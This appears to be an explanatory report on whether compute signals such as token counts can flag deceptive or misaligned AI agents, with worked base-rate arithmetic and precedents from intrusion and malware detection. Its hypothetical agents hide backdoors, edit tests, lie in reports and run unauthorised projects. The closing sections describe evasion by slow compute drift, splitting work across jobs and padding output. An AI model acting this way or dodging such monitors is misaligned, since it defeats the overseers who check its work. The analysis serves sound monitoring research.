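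A change in the tasks can cause similar trouble even if the model stays the same. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tests how well the length of an answer predicts whether it is correct. On one set of maths problems, the AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.93 for eight models, but it fell by 0.08 to 0.22 on other kinds of question, a larger drop than for any other signal tested. The paper studies mistakes rather than deception, but a threshold for detecting deception could well have the same weakness.

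The obvious solution is to keep updating the baseline, but a baseline that follows recent use can absorb a slow change. Let B be the baseline and X this week's average token use, and suppose the operator updates the baseline every week:

new B = 0.9B + 0.1X

Average use starts at 40,000 tokens per job and rises by 800 each week. The baseline lags, and the gap between them approaches 800 ÷ 0.1 = 8,000 tokens but never exceeds it. An alarm that sounds only when average use is 10,000 tokens above the baseline will therefore never sound, even though use doubles to 80,000 within 50 weeks. With a fixed baseline, it would have sounded in week 13.

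The growth in token use might come from harder bugs or from an agent taking on more and more work of its own. Operators can get some protection by keeping the old baseline alongside the new one and running a fixed set of reference tasks after every model update. If token use has risen on the reference tasks too, the model or its settings have probably changed. If it has risen only on live work, a change in the work is the more likely cause, though an agent might also behave differently on tasks it recognises as tests.

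### What an operator can correct for

The best correction for difficulty is to compare answers to the same question. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) does this to study how length relates to correctness. It takes many answers to each question and subtracts the question's average length from the length of each answer, leaving only the differences between answers to the same question. It excludes questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, since these can't show a difference between right and wrong answers. If the tasks in the difficulty example were repeated questions, this subtraction would give zero for every answer and remove the false signal.

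Operators rarely have both honest and deceptive answers to the same question, so they may have to group tasks by estimated difficulty. This helps less if the estimates are poor. Suppose a rater in the difficulty example labels 80 per cent of the tasks correctly at each level. Among tasks rated hard, deceptive answers average about 3,910 tokens and honest ones 3,180. Among tasks rated easy, the averages are 3,000 and 1,090. Deception appears to add tokens in both groups, even though it adds none in this example. The weak relationship that Bai and colleagues found between expert ratings and token use suggests that real labels may leave much of this error.

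An operator can safely match runs on the task, the prompt and the model, because these are all fixed before the run starts. Matching on the number of steps is riskier, because an agent may take extra steps to hide a failure. Comparing only runs with the same number of steps would then remove the difference the operator is looking for.

Another approach is to predict how many tokens a job should take and investigate jobs that use far more or far less. Asking the agent for the prediction does not work well. In Bai and colleagues' tests, the correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and the models' predictions were consistently too low. Trial runs give better predictions. When Smékal predicted the cost of a new problem from other problems alone, the typical error was 161 per cent. A single trial costing 11 cents reduced the error to 36 per cent, and ten trials reduced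 it to 25 per cent.

Ouyang and colleagues trained a forecasting system on records of past runs. In a test on repeated tasks, the ranges it predicted before each job were meant to contain 90 per cent of the actual totals but contained only 82 per cent. An operator who treated every total outside the range as an anomaly would have flagged 18 per cent of ordinary runs.

The system also revises its forecast during the job, which improves accuracy and helps with budgeting. But this could make monitoring harder, because if an agent starts an unauthorised project halfway through, the extra tokens will tend to raise the forecast as well as the total. The operator should keep the original forecast for comparison.

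The operator can also run the suspicious job again. *FlowPlan* (2026), which presents a way to make coding agents cheaper, shows how to analyse paired runs. The researchers calculate the difference in tokens between two methods on each problem. They use a permutation test, which randomly swaps the two labels many times and counts how often the swaps produce an average difference at least as large as the observed one.

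Paired runs work well for many jobs but are less informative about a single job. Smékal's spread of 1.34 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.29 in natural logarithms. The difference in log compute between two identical runs has a standard deviation of 0.29 × √2, or 0.41, so about 1 pair in 20 will differ by more than a factor of 2.25. More re-runs improve the estimate of usual compute use, but the suspicious run is still only one sample. Even if the operator knew the usual compute use exactly, about 1 honest run in 20 would differ from it by more than a factor of 1.8.

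The agent that hid a backdoor in its fix used 46,000 tokens instead of 40,000. That is a factor of 1.15, well inside that range. If the agent used 15 per cent more tokens on every job, an operator would need about 70 pairs of runs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

Matching cannot establish that deception caused a difference in length. *U-Space* (2026) makes the same point about estimates of a model's uncertainty, noting that a comparison of answers of similar length is still only observational. The researchers tested the effect of length directly by inserting extra reasoning while keeping the question and answer fixed. Morales and colleagues could run a controlled experiment on lying because they could tell a model to lie, but researchers cannot assign spontaneous deception in this way.

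Re-running a task also won't expose consistent misbehaviour. An agent that hides a backdoor every time will use about 46,000 tokens in both runs, so comparing their token use won't reveal the problem. Using a different model for the second run avoids this, but token use can differ by much more than 15 per cent between two honest models. The ideal comparison would be with a version of the same model that the operator knows to be honest, but an operator who had that version could use it for the task instead.

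## How often would a compute alarm be right?

If misbehaviour is rare, most of a detector's alarms will be false even when the detector is very accurate. Nobody has measured the recall or false-positive rate of a compute alarm for deception or goal drift, so the calculation here uses rates from an easier task, recognising AI training from GPU readings. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier did this with a recall of 98.9 per cent and a false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent.

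Suppose a detector this good monitors one million agent runs, 100 of which are misaligned:

True alarms: 0.989 × 100 ≈ 99

False alarms: 0.0306 × 999,900 ≈ 30,600

Precision: 99 ÷ (99 + 30,600) ≈ 0.3%

Only about 1 alarm in 310 is real. The general formula comes from Bayes' rule. If π is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate,

precision = πr ÷ (πr + (1 − π)f)

An alarm multiplies the odds of misalignment by r/f, about 32 here. This raises the probability that a run is misaligned from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 310, so an alarm is informative but almost always wrong.

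For half the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only about 99 false ones. That requires a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,000, about 300 times lower than the classifier's.

| Share of runs that are misaligned | Precision with the borrowed rates | False-positive rate needed for a precision of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 89% | 25% |
| 1 in 100 | 25% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 0.1% |
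| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03% | 0.001% |

The precision Rahman and Tajdari reported, 97.39 per cent, was high because most of their runs were training runs. The base rate of misbehaviour among deployed agents is unknown, and it depends on what counts as misbehaviour. In Xu and colleagues' consulting simulation, even the most honest model was deceptive in 21 per cent of its attempts, and at that rate about nine in ten alarms would be right. A rare hidden aim would have a base rate much nearer the bottom of the table, so a smaller share of alarms would be right.

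Improving recall would barely raise the detector's precision, which would still be about 0.3 per cent if it caught all 100 misaligned runs. Lowering the false-positive rate to 1 in 10,000 would raise precision to one-third, even if the detector caught only 50 of those runs.

A detector based on token counts would probably be far weaker than the borrowed detector. The earlier estimate for GPT-OSS, which assumed a σ of 0.6, gave an AUROC of about 0.80. With a threshold that flags 1 in 10,000 truthful answers, the token-count detector would catch fewer than 1 per cent of GPT-OSS's lies and about 3 per cent of Qwen's. To catch half the lies at that false-positive rate, a detector of this kind would need an AUROC of about 0.996.

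The example also understates false alarms because it counts each run once, whereas Rahman and Tajdari's rates apply to 30-second windows. An hour-long job contains 120 windows, so if the errors were independent, 98 per cent of harmless jobs of that length would set off at least one alarm. Errors in neighbouring windows are probably related, which would lower that share, but the operator would still need a stricter rule, such as Kimpson's three windows out of five.

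### The same problem in intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem decades ago. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small network with a million log records and two break-ins a day, each break-in affecting ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions.

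With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the detector raises about one false alarm a day, and two-thirds of its alarms are real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2 per cent of its alarms are real. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited mainly by how well it suppresses false alarms rather than how well it recognises attacks.

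Even a precision of one half may be too low. Axelsson knew of no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most would stop trusting a device that was wrong half the time. The operator in the main example, with 309 false alarms for every real one, would probably stop checking alarms long before finding a misaligned run.

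Axelsson also compared these requirements with published test results. The anomaly detectors' false-positive rates were at least ten times too high. Some signature detectors, which look for known attacks, came close to the target, but in one large evaluation such detectors did much worse on new attacks. These results are old, and detectors may have improved since. But a compute alarm is an anomaly detector, so the same arithmetic applies to it.

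Axelsson's more encouraging caveat is that an intruder who uses a stolen account for weeks leaves many traces, so a detector can accumulate evidence. Similarly, an agent that misbehaves on every job gives an operator many chances to notice. If an operator investigated only agents that set off the borrowed detector in at least 10 of 20 runs, there would be almost no false alarms, provided errors were independent from run to run. They might not be, since an agent that always gets the hardest jobs could set off the alarm repeatedly while doing honest work.

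Researchers later looked for ways to handle alarms with poor precision. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a middle course between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that researchers should analyse false positives as carefully as successful detections. For compute alarms, that would mean finding out which legitimate tasks set them off.

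### Malware and hardware counters

Malware detection is a closer precedent, because researchers have also tried to infer bad intent from measurements of computation. Several early studies reported that classifiers could recognise malware from a processor's performance counters. Zhou, Gupta and colleagues retested the idea in *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware: Myth or Fact?* (2018), running 962 malicious and 962 harmless programs 32 times each.

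Zhou and colleagues tested the classifiers in two ways. In the first, which some earlier studies had used, recordings of the same program could appear in both the training and test data, which makes the task easier. In the second, every test program was new to the classifier, as new malware would be.

| Classifier | F1, programs also in the training data | F1, new programs |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.8% | 81.3% |
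| Decision tree | 83.4% | 80.2% |
| Neural network | 78.8% | 35.7% |

The neural network performed very badly in the more realistic test, but the other two classifiers' results changed little. In a second test, Zhou and colleagues hid ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, inside the text editor Notepad++. No classifier detected the combination, even after training on the ransomware and Notepad++ separately.

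They explain that encrypting a file takes the same operations whether the user or a criminal holds the key, and no counter records who holds it. It is similarly difficult to use counters to tell a true sentence from a false one of equal length.

Half the programs in these tests were malware, so the scores do not measure how often an alarm would be right on an ordinary computer. Zhou and colleagues tried to estimate this but used the wrong rate. They applied a false discovery rate of 20 per cent, which is the share of alarms that are false, to all 1,323 programs in a standard Windows 7 installation and got 264 false alarms. They needed the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless programs that set off an alarm. For their random forest on new programs, the reported precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 14.5 per cent, or roughly 190 programs, which is still far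 too many for practical use.

Botacin and Grégio reply in *Why we need a theory of maliciousness* that counters work well for some kinds of malware, such as attacks that abuse the hardware itself. Rowhammer, for example, flips bits in a computer's memory through rapid, repeated access, which leaves an obvious trace in the counters. Botacin and Grégio compared counters with a conventional detector that looks at which functions a program calls.

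| Detector | Accuracy, ordinary malware | Accuracy, attacks on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 98% | 6% |
| Hardware counters | 85% | 96% |
| Both | 98% | 96% |

The original data contained only 50 programs that attacked hardware, so the 96 per cent figure is uncertain. Botacin and Grégio enlarged the set with variants of these programs, and each detector still did better on its own speciality, though by smaller margins. They also point out that one successful evasion does not make a method useless, since antivirus companies still use signatures that attackers know how to evade.

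Hardware performance counters seem able to detect malware that makes the hardware behave unusually, but not malware whose harm depends on who holds an encryption key. This suggests that compute monitoring should be better at detecting unauthorised cryptocurrency mining than at detecting lies.

In *A Cautionary Tale about Detecting Malware Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2021), Zhou, Gupta and colleagues repeated their objection but wrote that many later researchers had avoided the flaws they identified. The base-rate problem has lasted longer. In *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2026), Zeraatkar, Ramu and colleagues began with nearly twice as many harmless samples as malicious ones, then balanced them at 3,700 each. One of their neural networks was 82 per cent accurate with 16 counters and 77 per cent with two, but neither figure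 shows its precision when malware is rare.

### Alarm thresholds in practice

Companies already set alarms on their agents' compute use, mainly to control costs. AWS's *Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends collecting two to four weeks of baseline data and then setting a warning at two standard deviations and a critical alert at three. It also suggests fixed multiples as starting points:

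- tokens at five times the session average, to catch reasoning loops
- tool calls at three times the baseline rate
- memory storage that doubles within an hour
- the cost of a multi-agent job at twice its historical average.

These thresholds suit the faults they are meant for. The suspected endless loop in *The Reasoning Tax* used 18 times as many output tokens as the comparison model, so a fivefold threshold would have caught it. But misaligned behaviour may change compute use much less. In the payments example, five times the average is 200,000 tokens, while the agent that hid a backdoor used 46,000 and the one that edited the tests used 5,000. In the experiment by Morales and colleagues, prompted lies took at most about three times as many reasoning tokens as truthful answers, so a typical lie would not have set off the token alarm either.

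If token counts follow a normal distribution, about 1 harmless run in 740 lies more than three standard deviations above the average. Real token counts are usually skewed, with many moderate runs and a few very large ones, so that rate may not hold. The table compares a normal distribution, with an average of 40,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 10,000, to skewed distributions in which the logarithms of the counts are normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

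| Alarm threshold | False alarms per million harmless runs, normal | Skewed, σ = 0.6 | Skewed, σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average plus two standard deviations | 23,000 | 45,000 | 37,000 |
| Average plus three standard deviations | 1,300 | 17,000 | 18,000 |
| Five times the average | Practically none | 1,400 | 17,000 |

With skewed counts, the critical alert produces about 13 times as many false alarms as the normal distribution predicts. A low alarm set two standard deviations below the average could not be triggered in either skewed case, because the threshold is less than zero tokens. It would therefore miss a run that saved tokens by cheating.

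A few extreme runs can also disable the high alarm. Suppose the baseline contains 99 ordinary payments jobs and one that looped and used 1.2 million tokens, thirty times the average. The standard deviation rises from 10,000 to about 116,000 tokens, and the three-deviation threshold rises from 70,000 to about 400,000, so the alarm would miss almost everything it should catch.

Operators can reduce these problems by working with logarithms, using matched baselines, or setting the threshold at a percentile of past harmless runs. But no adjustment makes up for a shortage of data. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a false-positive rate is below 1 in 10,000, an operator needs about 30,000 harmless runs with no false alarms. A small company might not collect that many in four weeks, and it would have to be sure that the runs were harmless.

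The right threshold also depends on who responds to the alarm. Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alarms to miss less of it, while a cloud provider would probably choose a higher threshold to avoid flagging legitimate customers.

### Combining signals

A natural response to poor precision is to wait until two detectors agree. If both have the borrowed rates and make their errors independently, the chance that both flag a harmless run is

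0.0306 × 0.0306 ≈ 0.00094

If an alarm required two independent detectors to flag the same run, a million runs would produce about 940 false alarms instead of 30,600. Both detectors would flag about 98 of the 100 misaligned runs, so precision would rise from 0.3 to 9.5 per cent. Requiring a third independent detector to flag the run as well would raise precision to 77 per cent.

This works only if the errors are independent. The joint false-positive rate of detectors A and B is

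P(A and B flag | harmless) = P(A flags | harmless) × P(B flags | harmless, A flags)

Suppose alarm A monitors tokens and alarm B monitors GPU time. Difficult but harmless jobs raise both, so B might flag half of the harmless runs that A flags, rather than 3 per cent. About 15,300 false alarms would remain, and precision would be 0.6 per cent. Tokens, latency, GPU hours and spending often measure the same extra work, so four alarms based on them may provide little more evidence than one.

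Botacin and Grégio's combined detector did well because its two parts failed on different kinds of malware. *Robust Hardware-Assisted Malware Detection*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, similarly argues that a robust detector needs different kinds of measurements, not just more classifiers. A record of which files an AI agent opened or which machines it contacted might usefully complement a token count. But adding a poor signal can do harm, as when resource features made the *LumiMAS* detector worse at spotting memory poisoning.

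### Using an alarm to start a second check

Compute data may be more useful for choosing which runs to examine more closely than for deciding which agents are misaligned. ROME's developers used firewall alerts in a similar way, matching them with the agent's logs.

In the million-run example, suppose a second language model reads the agent's full log after every usage alarm. Suppose also, using invented rates, that it flags 80 per cent of the misaligned runs it checks and 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

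| Stage | Misaligned runs | Harmless runs | Share misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the usage alarm | 99 | 30,600 | 0.3% |
| Flagged again by the reader | 79 | 306 | 21% |

People then have 385 cases to investigate, which would take about 190 hours at half an hour each. The usage alarm also cuts the number of logs the reader processes by 97 per cent. Without the alarm, the reader would process all one million logs and flag 80 misaligned runs and about 10,000 harmless ones.

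For the payments job that took ten hours, the reader would compare the process log with the assignment. A mining program would be easy to spot in the log. A long series of failed tests would probably clear the agent, unless it had faked the tests to hide something else.

The benefit depends on how good the usage alarm is. By the earlier estimate for GPT-OSS's lies, a threshold that flags 5 per cent of harmless runs catches 32 per cent of misaligned ones. The reader would receive only 32 of the 100 misaligned runs and flag about 26 of them, along with 500 harmless runs. A screening alarm therefore needs high recall, and the operator should send the reader a random sample of unflagged runs to estimate what the alarm misses.

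The reader may also make more mistakes on flagged runs, which tend to be long and complicated. If its false-positive rate on them were 5 per cent instead of 1, it would flag about 1,530 harmless runs, and only about 5 per cent of the cases sent to people would be real.

### Other ways to monitor an agent

Compute signals are cheap and need little access, but they establish less about an agent's aims than some other methods can.

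| Method | Access needed | Cost | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute signals | Usage records or chip readings | Very low, since operators collect many of them anyway | How much computation took place, when, and sometimes what kind |
| Reading the chain of thought | The full reasoning text | A model call or a person's time for each run | What the model wrote about its plans |
| Probing activations | The model's internal numbers and labelled examples | Low per run, but building the probe takes work | Whether the model's internal state resembles known cases |
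| Watching network traffic | Control of the network | Low, with established tools | Which machines the agent contacted, or tried to |

Network monitoring comes closest to providing direct evidence of a broken rule. If an agent is forbidden to contact outside machines, a single attempt is a violation whatever the motive, and the operator doesn't need a baseline of normal traffic to recognize it. But an agent that lies in its report to the user sends no unusual traffic. A probe that reads the model's activations might detect the lie if it was trained on similar lies, but a company that rents a model usually can't see the activations.

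Only the chain of thought can contain a plan in plain words, but the model may leave the plan out. In the dilemmas that Yuan and colleagues studied in 2026, the reasoning before a deceptive recommendation gave little sign that the model would deceive.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests that overseers may learn less from models' written reasoning in future. GPT-6 Astra can apparently do some tasks without writing out its reasoning, and designs such as the full-bandwidth transformer could hide more of a model's reasoning.

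The evidence is mixed. Sheffield and colleagues found only slow growth in how much models can compute between readable steps, and OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have given early warning of the Hugging Face attack. These findings concern different models and tasks, so together they do not establish a rate of decline.

Compute signals can make up for only part of the loss, because a token count also misses reasoning inside a forward pass. A token count can reveal filler tokens like those in Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, so an operator could look for runs in which the count rises but the text contains little useful work. Such a run might still be harmless, since a model stuck in a loop produces the same pattern.

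### When the alarm becomes a target

A signal can lose its value if developers train a model against it. Suppose a model's deceptive answers are twice as long as its honest ones, and training penalises answers that set off the length alarm. The model can stop setting off the alarm by becoming honest or by deceiving in fewer words, and training rewards both equally. Developers could also weaken the signal by accident if they train a model to write less in order to save money.

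A system that knows about an alarm could also work around it without further training. If the payments agent knew the threshold was five hours, it could split a nine-hour private project across several jobs. It could also pad its output to hide a shortcut or, if the baseline follows recent use, increase its compute use slowly. Axelsson described the equivalent risk in security, where an attacker can train an anomaly detector to treat illegitimate activity as normal.

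Malware research shows how such a contest can develop. Zeraatkar and colleagues report that Islam and colleagues found attackers could work out how a counter-based detector made its decisions, then alter their malware with little effort to evade it. A defence that switched at random between several detectors caught more of the altered malware. An attacker who knew exactly how the defence worked could in theory still evade it, but this became harder as the number of detectors grew.

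Operators of AI agents could use a similar defence by varying which measurements they check and keeping the thresholds out of any files the agent can read. Developers could also choose at least one signal never to use in training. A change in that signal would be easier to interpret, although training against a related measure, such as total cost, could still affect it.
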